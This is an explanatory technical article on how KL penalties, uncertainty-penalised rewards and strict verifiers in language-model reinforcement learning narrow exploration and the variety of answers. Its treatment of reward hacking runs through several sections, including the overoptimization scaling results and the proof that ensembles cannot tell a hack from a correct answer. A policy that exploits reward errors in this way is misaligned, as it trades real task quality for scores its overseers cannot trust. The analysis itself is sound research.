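# How cautious and reject-by-default rewards suppress exploration in reinforcement learning

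## How a policy learns from reward, and why designers make the reward cautious

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that train a model by scoring its attempts at a task. Each attempt receives a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. AI developers use it on language models that have already learned to predict text, partly to make the models' answers more useful to people and partly to improve their results in mathematics and programming.

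The reward rarely measures exactly what the designer wants, and training tends to produce answers that exploit its errors. Many designers therefore make the reward cautious. They lower it where they doubt the score, or give no reward unless a check accepts the answer. Both measures can also reduce or remove the reward for correct but unusual answers, leaving little in training to make the model produce more of them.

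### Sampling, scoring, updating

The *policy* is the model being trained. For a given prompt, it defines a probability distribution over answers, where π(y) is the probability that it writes answer y. In one round of training, the policy samples several answers to a prompt, a scorer gives each a reward, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. The process then repeats with the next prompt.

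The scorer may be a *reward model*, a network trained on human comparisons to score answers in place of human judges. It may also be a *verifier*, a program or model that accepts or rejects answers, for instance by comparing a final number with an answer key or by running code against tests. Training with a verifier is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts learning from scores with ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict a given text token by token. A score applies to a whole response and marks some responses as better than others without supplying one to copy.

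The policy learns only from the answers it samples. (The probability of an unsampled answer can still change, since all answers share the same weights, but that answer's quality has no influence on the change.) *Exploration* means sampling answers whose value is not yet known, so that the policy can learn from them. A language model normally gives every possible text some positive probability, as *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) notes, so the policy could in principle sample any answer. In practice, the number of draws limits which answers it finds. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) drew 16 answers per prompt and went through their prompts eight times, which makes 128 draws per prompt. If the policy did not change over those draws, an answer with a probability of 1 per cent would turn up at least once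 for 72 per cent of prompts, and an answer with a probability of 0.01 per cent would turn up for 1.3 per cent.

How hard the update pushes depends on the algorithm. A common one for RLVR is GRPO, Group Relative Policy Optimization, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. It scores each answer against the group of G answers to the same prompt:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

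Here r_i is the reward of answer i, and A_i is its *advantage*. A positive advantage raises the answer's probability and a negative one lowers it. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 8 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has advantage +1 and each wrong one −1. If only one is correct, it has advantage +3.9 and the other fifteen have −0.26 each. A rare correct answer is therefore strongly reinforced, provided the policy samples it and the verifier accepts it.

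If all sixteen rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no learning signal. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, reports that such groups are common even when the verifier makes no mistakes. According to *OR Else* (2026), the estimate's usefulness depends on the group's size and how much its rewards vary.

### The charge for leaving the reference model

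Designers usually do not let the policy chase reward freely. They keep a fixed copy of the starting model, the *reference model*, and charge the policy for departing from it. The policy then has to maximise

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second term, the *KL penalty*, is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution π has moved from the reference model's distribution π_ref. The divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the policy's answers, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. β sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence.

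This problem has an exact solution, which Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give in the standard form:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The best policy π* gives each answer its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one (the sign ∝ means "proportional to"). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as an update of belief, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, treat it as a target that training moves the policy toward.

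Suppose the reference model gives the correct answer 1 per cent of the time, and that answer earns a reward of 1 while everything else earns 0. With β = 0.2, the factor exp(1/0.2) is about 148, so the correct answer has weight 1.48 against 0.99 for all the rest, and the best policy gives it 60 per cent of the time. That policy earns an average reward of 0.60 and has a penalty of 0.42 for its distance from the reference model, for a net of 0.18. A policy that always gave the correct answer would earn 1 but have a penalty of 0.92, for a net of 0.08. At β = 1, the best policy stays close to the reference model and gives the correct answer 2.7 per cent of the time. At β = 0.1, it gives the correct answer more than 99 per cent of the time.

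*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the formula holds whether the reward comes from a reward model or a verifier, but that practical algorithms such as GRPO only approximate the objective. In RLVR, the penalty is also optional. The optimum is therefore best read as the target of training, which a real run may miss.

### Reward hacking

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of what goes wrong without restraint. It tested how true quality changes as a policy's learned score rises. Human labels were too expensive for that many measurements, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller proxy reward models learned from those labels. The researchers then optimised GPT-3 policies against a proxy and tracked both the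 proxy and gold scores.

As the proxy score kept rising, the gold score rose for a while and then fell. This is *reward hacking*, which means gaining reward by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the task well. It happened with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL distance and a and b are fitted constants. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b). At twice that d, which is four times the KL distance, the answers are no better than at the start.

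Larger reward models and more comparison data gave better gold scores. In this experiment, the KL penalty acted like stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend heavily on training settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that how far a policy can safely move depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, the true gain over the starting policy grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of the KL budget K and log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Raising K improves true quality until it reaches log M. Beyond that, the data cannot guide further movement, and the policy risks fitting the proxy's errors. They tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter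 gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gains closely followed the square root of log M, which grows by only 40 per cent over that 500-fold range. More data lets a policy move further safely, but the limit rises slowly, which is a fair argument for some caution while data is limited.

### Two ways of making the reward cautious

The KL penalty charges for distance whatever the reason for it. Other measures change the reward itself.

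A *pessimistic reward* is an estimated reward that the designer lowers in proportion to the uncertainty of the estimate:

cautious reward = estimate − λ × uncertainty

where λ sets the degree of caution. The uncertainty often comes from disagreement among several reward models. A shopper who picks a kettle with 4.6 stars from two thousand reviews over one with 4.9 stars from three reviews is reasoning this way. The 4.9 kettle may well be the better one. But if the shop contains thousands of kettles with three reviews each, the highest averages among them will mostly be flukes, and a policy that searches over a vast number of possible answers is in the same position. It will come across answers that the reward model overrates, and those are the ones training would reinforce.

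A *fail-closed gate* is a check that gives no reward unless it positively accepts the answer, so doubt, errors and timeouts all count as rejection. It blocks wrong answers, but it can also reject correct ones. In RLVR, a checker that compares strings can reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2", as Gupta and Joshi point out. Some training set-ups also penalise any answer that runs past the length limit, even if it was on course to be correct.

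A *false rejection* (or false negative) is a correct answer that the verifier rejects, and a *false acceptance* (or false positive) is a wrong answer that it accepts. Designers who choose a strict verifier mostly fear false acceptances, with some reason. Gupta and Joshi cite language-model judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon. But strictness leads to more false rejections, at rates that differ enormously between verifiers.

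A gate is stricter than a pessimistic reward because it removes a promising but doubtful answer's entire score, while a pessimistic reward can leave part of it.

### What "exploration collapse" can mean

People who worry that caution suppresses exploration often use the term "exploration collapse" for three different outcomes that need to be measured separately: the policy stays near the reference model, it loses variety among good answers, or it fails to find new correct ones.

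KL distance is a rough measure of how close a policy stays to the reference model. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n to get a comparable improvement, so KL distances do not compare well across methods. Changes unrelated to reward can also increase the distance, and a small, well-aimed change can alter the policy's behaviour a great deal.

A small distance also doesn't guarantee variety. Suppose the reference model uses four correct methods equally often and the policy ends up using only one. The KL distance is log 4, about 1.4. Raising the probability of an answer from one in ten thousand to 60 per cent gives a distance of about 4.9, so the policy can drop three familiar methods and stay much closer to the reference model than if it learned one new one.

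*Mode collapse* is a loss of variety in which the policy concentrates on one or a few kinds of answer though others are as good. The usual measure of variety is entropy, which is zero if the policy always does the same thing and highest if it spreads its probability evenly. Wu and colleagues measured the entropy of both individual tokens and final answers on mathematics problems. In ProRL, a small reasoning model trained at length with GRPO, average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 while answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66. The model had become less certain about each token on average, but its final answers varied less. Its accuracy rose from 54.5 to 65.4 per cent over the same training. On problems with one right answer, this narrowing is mostly good, since much of the lost variety was in the mistakes.

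A better test here measures variety among correct answers only. Semantic diversity measures do this by grouping answers that mean the same thing, often with a second model as judge. d'Aliberti and colleagues avoided the judge by building tasks where the verifier also identifies which solution each answer uses. They measure the chance that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions, 1 − Σ q_c², where q_c is the share of correct answers that use solution c. This is 0 if all correct answers use the same solution and 1/2 if they split evenly between two. A model can be fully accurate and still produce little variety. GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong OpenAI model from July 2026, was correct on all 1,024 attempts at a set of 128 graph-colouring problems, but eight attempts at a problem gave on average only 1.16 different colourings.

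The usual measure of how well a policy finds new correct answers is *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a single answer to a problem has probability P of being correct, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct is 1 − (1 − P)^k. At k = 1, pass@k is the same as accuracy. With k in the hundreds or thousands, it shows whether the policy can reach a solution at all.

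Pass@k does not measure variety, because its formula contains only P. Suppose a policy is right 10 per cent of the time, with its correct answers spread evenly over three solutions, and training makes it right 90 per cent of the time with a single solution. Pass@8 rises from 57 per cent to almost 100, while the chance that two correct answers differ falls from 2/3 to 0. Even the expected number of distinct correct answers in eight tries rises, from 0.7 to 1, because the policy is right more often.

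Training can also make a model more accurate on a single attempt while reducing the share of problems it can solve over many attempts. On a set of leg-counting puzzles, Wu and colleagues found that ProRL solved 28 per cent in one attempt, compared with 4 per cent for its starting model. Given 1,024 attempts, the starting model solved 40 per cent and ProRL 30 per cent. Across all their benchmarks, a second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model had solved.

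Forgetting an old solution and failing to find a new one lower pass@k in the same way, so counting gained and lost questions separately, as Wu and colleagues do, gives better evidence. Even so, over thousands of attempts, a rare false acceptance can make an unsolved question look solved. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that pass@k declines at large k because of training too long on problems the policy already solves, and that RLVR does extend what a model can solve. *SPS* (2026), which proposes its own training method, treats pass@128 as only an indirect proxy for exploration and also reports the similarity between reasoning paths.

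Trying to improve one outcome can also make another worse. d'Aliberti and colleagues trained a small model with KL penalties of different strengths. Stronger penalties preserved more variety among correct answers but lowered pass@8.

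## How the KL penalty preserves the reference model's preferences

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty also fixes how that policy divides its probability between any two answers. Write it out for answer a and for answer b, then divide one by the other. The constant that makes the probabilities sum to one appears in both and cancels, which leaves

π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

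The best policy therefore keeps the reference model's odds between the two answers unless their rewards differ. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* draws two conclusions from this, one for equal rewards and one for slightly different rewards.

### When correct answers earn the same reward

When two answers earn the same reward, the exponential is 1, and their odds are the same at the optimum as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. This is the normal case in RLVR, where every accepted answer earns 1. Suppose the reference model solves a problem by a familiar method with probability 0.20, by a rare method with probability 0.002, and otherwise gets it wrong. The odds of the familiar method over the rare one are 100 to 1 both before training and at the optimum. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy uses the familiar method 99 per cent of the time and the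 rare one 1 per cent.

The rare method's probability has still risen, from 0.2 per cent to 1 per cent, because the wrong answers lost probability. GX-Chen and colleagues write that equal rewards never promote a low-probability answer, which is true of its odds against other correct answers but not of its probability. Lowering β further cannot raise the rare method above 1 per cent, because the wrong answers have almost no probability left to lose. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the policy, does not help either, because it also leaves the odds between equally rewarded answers unchanged.

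The rare method stays rare here because it competes with another correct answer. If the familiar method were wrong, the same β would raise the rare one from 0.2 per cent to 98 per cent. A weak KL penalty therefore does little to suppress a rare answer that is the only solution, but when the reference model already solves a problem one way, the penalty preserves its neglect of a second solution.

### When rewards differ a little

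The table gives the odds of the familiar method against the rare one at the optimum when one method's reward is 0.05 higher than the other's.

| β | Equal rewards | Rare method earns 0.05 more | Familiar method earns 0.05 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 to 1 | 95 to 1 | 105 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 100 to 1 | 61 to 1 | 165 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 100 to 1 | 0.67 to 1 | about 15,000 to 1 |
| 0.001 | 100 to 1 | about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ to 1 | about 5 × 10²³ to 1 |

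At β = 0.01 the rare method is more likely than the familiar one, and at β = 0.001 the familiar one has almost no probability left. The two are equally likely at β ≈ 0.011, where the reward gap equals β times the gap between their log probabilities under the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this rule in a small simulation with two good answers worth 0.75 and 1.0. By this rule, the two answers should be equally likely at β = 0.132, and the trained policies switched preference between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the reference model's odds in favor of the higher-reward answer by about 10⁴³.

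If a reward model supplies the scores, a gap of 0.05 may be noise, but a small β turns it into a near-certain preference for the higher-scoring answer. A cautious reward can produce the values in the last column of the table by deducting 0.05 from an answer for being unfamiliar. This deduction hardly matters at β = 1 but almost eliminates the answer at β = 0.01.

A large β and a small β therefore fail in different ways. At β = 1 with equal rewards, the policy in the example still gives varied answers, but only 41 per cent of them are correct. At β = 0.001 it is almost always right, but even a tiny difference in reward between correct answers determines which one it gives. Raising β to restore variety also brings back the mistakes, the same trade-off that d'Aliberti and colleagues saw in training.

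### Paying more for rare correct answers

GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the rewards so that the odds between good answers come out even. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), first sets a threshold for a good answer. Among the sampled answers that reach it, MARA takes the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor z. Every good answer y then earns

r(z) + β · log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y))

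while answers below the threshold keep their ordinary reward. In the example at β = 0.1, the rare method would earn 1.46 instead of 1. That bonus exactly offsets its lower starting probability, and the best policy uses each method half the time.

In one test, researchers asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Under the ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the starting model favoured. With MARA, many runs came close to an even split and still learned the format. The gains were smaller on drug design, where the researchers added MARA to REINVENT, an established reinforcement learning method for generating molecules. At the lower of two quality thresholds, the number of unique good molecules rose from 6,569 to 6,834 on one task and from 5,433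 to 5,635 on the other. The number of broadly different molecular structures did not improve, going from 67 to 59 and from 35 to 36, changes within or close to the spread between runs.

MARA can only raise the reward of answers that the policy samples and the scorer rates as good. A correct answer that a cautious reward scores below the threshold gets no bonus. The bonus also grows with rarity, so a rare wrong answer that the verifier accepts by mistake gets a large one. MARA corrects the KL penalty's bias toward familiar answers, but it needs a more reliable scorer than ordinary training does.

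### Why training can concentrate further than its target

The experiment with 1 and 2 does not quite fit the ratio formula. Equal rewards should have preserved the starting model's odds, but nearly every run ended up producing only one number, and not always the one the starting model favoured. The training process itself must have made the outputs somewhat more concentrated.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to how often each answer turns up. They analyse an idealised learner that maximises average reward and chooses directly among final outcomes. The push on outcome i is p_i·A_i, its probability times its advantage (here simply its reward minus the average), and the log of the odds between two outcomes changes at the rate

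p_i·A_i − p_j·A_j

In the running example, both correct methods start with an advantage of 1 − 0.202 = 0.798. The familiar method gets a push of 0.16 and the rare method gets 0.0016, because the policy samples the familiar method a hundred times as often. The familiar method then becomes even more likely relative to the rare one, which widens the difference in push.

Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable under this objective, which is a little strong for equally rewarded answers in a real run. These answers share an advantage equal to the policy's error rate, so the push toward collapse fades as the policy improves. A KL penalty also pulls the odds between them back toward the reference model's, though weakly if β is small. But the policy can drift a long way before either effect slows it much. In one of their experiments, an agent on a grid could reach two equally rewarded end points,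 one by 35 paths and the other by 7. The agent reached both early in training, but GRPO's updates then shifted it to the first almost 100 per cent of the time, despite a bonus for keeping its choices varied.

Sinha and colleagues' remedy, *inverse probability scaling*, divides each reward by the share of the sampled group that reached the same outcome. They tested it on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid answers, all of which are known. Compared with ordinary GRPO, the scaling raised the share of valid answers recovered from 16 to 44 per cent on causal puzzles, from 32 to 90 per cent on three-dimensional reconstruction and from 10 to 61 per cent on puzzles about Boolean rules. The method depends on matching and counting outcomes within a group. With groups of four, which are too small to estimate frequencies well, it recovered only 18 per cent of the valid answers on the causal puzzles.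 Essays and long proofs rarely repeat word for word, so using the method on them would first require a way to decide which ones count as the same.

Training software can also depart from its intended objective. It estimates the KL divergence from samples and includes the estimate either in the reward or, as in GRPO, in the loss that the optimiser minimises. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) show in *A Comedy of Estimators* that GRPO's approach gives a biased gradient, meaning that even on average it differs from the gradient of the intended penalty. They trained two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics. GRPO's approach was stable, but including a simpler estimate in the reward, which gives an unbiased gradient, led to better results on mathematics and college science questions.

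### When the model cannot represent the target

With binary rewards, as the KL penalty's weight β shrinks, the best policy approaches the reference model with all rejected answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this the *filtered model*, which keeps the reference model's odds among accepted answers. Without a KL penalty, the objective would score this policy the same as one that repeats a single correct answer, since both earn an average reward of 1.

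A network may be unable to represent the filtered model. A language model writes one token at a time, so it can repeat a memorised answer just by producing the right next token at each step. Matching the filtered model is harder because the network must assign the right probabilities at every point where accepted answers branch. Those probabilities can depend on whether text it has not yet written will pass the check.

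When no available policy matches the target exactly, the best one has the highest value of acceptance rate minus β times KL divergence from the reference model. Suppose a varied policy passes 95 per cent of the time at a divergence of 1, and a policy that always gives the same answer passes every time at a divergence of 5. The second policy's reward is 0.05 higher and its penalty is 4β higher, so it scores better overall whenever β is below 0.0125. With β that low, a small gain in acceptance rate can outweigh a large loss of variety.

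Dymetman calculated this exactly in a small model. It has three possible tokens and generates sequences of three tokens, and the verifier accepts the nine of the 27 possible sequences whose first and last tokens match. The policy's choice of each token depends only on the one before it, so its choice of the third token cannot depend directly on the first. At β = 0.2, the trained policy put 97 per cent of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token throughout, and at β = 0.1 it put 97 per cent on just one of them. The filtered model gives about 49 per cent to the six accepted sequences that contain two different tokens, which the trained policy rarely produces.

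The same limited model could have come much closer to the filtered model, but with lower accuracy. The version that covered the filtered model best, by one standard measure, passed only 39 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for the reference model. In this toy example, concentration made the model much more accurate. A large language model is far more flexible, and Dymetman offers the extension to real systems as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. A policy that could represent the filtered model also collapsed at small β, because the early training steps led it toward a single answer. Starting it from a solution trained at moderate β reduced the collapse considerably, which suggests lowering the penalty in stages.

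Other researchers attribute more of the problem to the kind of divergence. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, argue that ordinary reinforcement learning implicitly minimises a divergence that favours concentrating on part of the target. Their alternative, as Dymetman summarises it, has a setting that trades accuracy against coverage of the filtered model. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also propose replacing the usual divergence, to protect performance over many attempts. GX-Chen and colleagues think the choice of divergence matters less than β and the rewards. These positions can be reconciled. If a policy can match its target exactly, minimising either divergence leads to the same policy, but otherwise the divergence determines which part of the target is lost.

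### A probability above zero

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which concerns models that check individual steps of reasoning, offers a short proof that the best policy under a KL penalty cannot collapse onto one or a few answers. The reference probability and the exponential factor are both always positive, so the policy never rules out any answer.

The first half of that conclusion is correct, but the second half follows only if "collapse" means a probability of exactly zero. In the bottom right cell of the table, the rare method has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²⁴, which is above zero but too low for any training run to sample. The paper itself notes that the policy concentrates on the highest-valued answers as the penalty shrinks.

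The objective also barely changes if a rare answer disappears. With equal rewards and β = 0.1, the best policy in the example scores 0.84 (reward minus penalty). A policy that never uses the rare method scores about 0.001 less, a difference that sampling noise would easily hide. A method that no longer appears in the samples contributes nothing to the estimate of either the reward or the penalty.

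### When the reference model is overconfident

So far the reference model has only passed on its preferences. It can also block learning if it is confident where it has no knowledge. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found this in simulated robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as joint movements. Their reference policy imitated expert demonstrations and gave each action as a bell curve with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. For a policy with mean μ, the KL divergence then contains the term

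(μ − μ₀)² / (2σ₀²)

If σ₀ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the KL penalty for the same departure from the reference becomes a hundred times larger. The variance of neural networks trained on the demonstrations shrank to almost nothing in situations they did not cover, so the penalty was largest where the reference policy was least reliable.

To isolate the effect of the reference policy's variance, Rudner and colleagues used a door-opening task for a robot hand. Every reference policy had the same mean actions, which opened the door about 80 per cent of the time, and only the variance differed. When the variance came from a neural network, the trained policies succeeded at most 20 per cent of the time and eventually got worse. When it came from a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from its data, success reached nearly 100 per cent. Setting a minimum variance of about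 0.01 for the neural networks did not fix the problem, because the reference needed to be uncertain in the right places.

Language models choose from a finite list of tokens, so their penalty grows logarithmically as the reference probability falls and does not explode in this way. The penalty for a new answer can still be large if the reference model is overconfident. At β = 0.1, the best policy gives the only correct answer 98 per cent of the time if its reference probability is 0.002, but only 2 per cent of the time if it is one in a million. An overconfident reference model can thus keep a correct answer rare even when the verifier would always accept it.

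### Sameness in open-ended writing

Creative requests have no single right answer, so less varied answers can't be explained as a reduction in errors. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, another small open model, on real chat requests with a learned reward model, then measured its answers to a separate set of creative questions. GRPO increased variety in wording from 0.413 to 0.497 on a measure of distinct word sequences, but variety in meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193, a drop about twice its standard error. The average number of functionally different answers barely changed, from 4.01 to 3.96.

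MARA raised the number of different answers to 4.14 or 4.62, depending on the direction of the penalty, but variety in meaning was 0.186 or 0.193, no better than with GRPO. GX-Chen and colleagues attribute lost diversity to the target distribution, in which small differences in reward become large differences in probability. Sinha and colleagues attribute it to the extra reinforcement that common outcomes receive. Neither explanation accounts for why MARA didn't improve variety in meaning. One possible reason is that MARA evens out the probabilities of individual texts, not of ideas. A popular idea can be worded in more ways than an unusual one, so it would still get most of the probability even if every good text were equally likely.

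## How an uncertainty penalty treats an unfamiliar answer

When β is small, even a slight deduction can make an unfamiliar answer almost disappear from the policy's outputs. The size of a pessimistic reward's deduction depends on how the designer measures uncertainty and on the weight λ given to it.

### Where the uncertainty estimate comes from

An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single number, with no estimate of how reliable it is. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the data, such as people disagreeing about which of two summaries is better, and more data will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, which more data would reduce. Pessimistic rewards are meant to penalise epistemic uncertainty.

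The most common estimate of uncertainty comes from an *ensemble*, several reward models trained for the same task. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five on identical data and changed only the random seed. Such models tend to agree where the data determine the score. Elsewhere, their scores depend on chance differences in training and diverge. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found this in sets of 25 reward models that were almost equally accurate on familiar data. When two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on both summaries and dialogue.

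Training several large models is expensive. A cheaper method keeps one network and makes only its last layer Bayesian, which means keeping a range of plausible weights for that layer instead of one set. The network turns each answer into a list of numbers z, its features, and the last layer combines them into a score. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, gives the uncertainty as

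σ = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

The matrix H records the directions in which the paired answers in the training data differed. σ is small if many comparisons covered the direction of z and large if few did. H does not depend on which answer people preferred, so swapping the winner and loser in every comparison would reverse what the last layer learned to reward but leave σ unchanged.

Other methods measure distance from familiar answers directly. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) penalises answers whose features lie far from those of the starting model's answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then uses the network's prediction error as σ. Researchers had long used such errors as a bonus for novelty, but Yu and colleagues use them as a penalty.

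### Turning several scores into one reward

Coste and colleagues compared three rules for combining the scores R_1, …, R_K that an ensemble gives to one answer:

- *Mean aggregation* uses the average score, μ.
- *Worst-case optimisation* uses the lowest score, min R_i.
- *Uncertainty-weighted optimisation* uses μ − λσ², where σ² is the variance of the scores.

One model that gives an answer far too high a score still pulls up the mean, so the mean is not really cautious. The minimum protects against this as long as at least one model does not overrate the answer. Coste and colleagues consider it an advantage that the minimum has no λ to tune, but the number of models has a similar effect to λ. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average 1.16σ below the mean and the lowest of ten is 1.54σ below it, so adding models increases the penalty.

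The third rule depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward doubles μ but quadruples σ², so a λ that suits one reward model may be far too strong for another. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried subtracting the standard deviation instead of the variance, which avoids this problem.

All three rules depend on scores from different models being comparable, which they may not be. Reward models usually learn from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so adding 3 to every score for that prompt does not affect their training. Two models can therefore rank all the answers identically and still give very different scores. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, warn that a high variance may reflect only these offsets. The offsets cancel out of the mean when answers to one prompt are compared, but they can affect which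 model gives the minimum score. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a term to the reward models' training that keeps scores centred near zero.

### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from a single formula. They treat an answer's reward as a probability distribution p over possible values and imagine an adversary who can replace p with a gloomier distribution Q. The adversary wants the average reward under Q to be as low as possible, but pays β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

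minimum over Q of E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p)

The adversary's best choice is to multiply the probability of each value r by exp(−r/β), which shifts weight toward low rewards, and then divide by C = E_p[exp(−r/β)] so that the probabilities sum to one. For this choice, log(Q/p) equals −r/β − log C, so the adversary's payment comes to −E_Q[r] − β·log C. Adding the average reward E_Q[r] cancels the first term and leaves

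pessimistic reward = −β · log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

When β is very large, the penalty for changing p keeps the adversary from changing it, and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, that penalty disappears, the adversary moves all the weight to the lowest score, and the formula gives the minimum. If p is a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), the result is exactly μ − σ²/(2β), which is uncertainty-weighted optimisation with λ = 1/(2β).

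The derivation gives designers a default for λ, but it assumes the same β for the adversary and for the policy's KL penalty. Hahami and colleagues make this assumption for simplicity and say that the two need not match. Coste and colleagues had earlier reported training runs with a much milder penalty, λ = 0.1, and a KL penalty of 0.01, for which the default would be λ = 50. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely tuned λ may compensate for poor estimates of σ.

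The Gaussian rule can also give an answer a lower reward than any model in the ensemble gave it. Hahami and colleagues illustrate this with ten reward models, eight of which rate a suspect answer highly while two do not. If the eight give it 1 and the two give it 0, the mean is 0.8 and the minimum is 0.

| β | Exact formula | Gaussian rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −0.09 |
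| 0.01 | 0.02 | −8.09 |

With the exact formula, the adversary can only reweight scores that the models gave, and the term added for reweighting is never negative, so the result cannot fall below the lowest score. The Gaussian rule replaces the ten scores with a bell curve that has the same mean and variance. This curve has no lower limit, so with a small β the adversary can shift weight far into the lower tail, to rewards that no model gave.

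Five scores are also too few to estimate a variance well. If the scores are drawn from a bell curve, the typical relative error of an estimate from K models is √(2/(K − 1)), which is 71 per cent for five models. If the true variance is 0.16, nine estimates in ten will fall between about 0.03 and 0.38. At β = 0.1 and λ = 5, the low end of that range cuts the answer's weight in the best policy to about a quarter, and the high end cuts it to about 1 in 175 million. Reducing the error to 10 per cent would take 201 models. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian rule for small ensembles, because finer details of the distribution are even harder to estimate.

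### A correct answer and a reward hack with the same score

Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference model gives a conventional answer to a prompt 90 per cent of the time, with μ = 0.6 and σ = 0.1. It gives an unusual correct answer 1 per cent of the time, with μ = 1.0 and σ = 0.4. A worthless reward hack has the same reference probability, μ and σ as the unusual answer. The remaining 8 per cent goes to poor answers with μ = 0 and σ = 0.1, which the best policy almost never gives.

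| | No penalty | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of unusual to conventional | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.0003 |
| Probability of conventional answer | 45% | 79% | 99.9% |
| Probability of unusual correct answer | 27% | 11% | 0.03% |
| Probability of reward hack | 27% | 11% | 0.03% |

The reference model's odds of the unusual answer against the conventional one are 1 to 90, or 0.011. Without a penalty, the reward gap of 0.4 multiplies them by exp(4), about 55. At λ = 5, the Gaussian default for this β, the unusual answer's reward drops from 1.0 to 0.2 and the conventional answer's only from 0.6 to 0.55. The unusual answer ends up about 30 times less likely than it was before training. In 128 draws, the optimal policy would produce it at least once for 4 per cent of such prompts, against 72 per cent for the reference model. (Fewer samples also mean fewer chances to collect the labels that could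 lower its σ.)

The penalty also removes the hack, but it cannot favour the correct answer over the hack, because both have the same μ and σ. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that this limit applies to any ensemble's scores. Each score is the answer's true quality plus that model's error. If the true quality rises by some amount and every model's error falls by the same amount, all the scores stay the same. The models' average of 1.0 could come from an answer worth 1.0 that they score correctly on average, or from a worthless one that they overrate by 1.0 on average. Telling these apart requires outside evidence, such as a check of the answer itself, or further assumptions about the errors.

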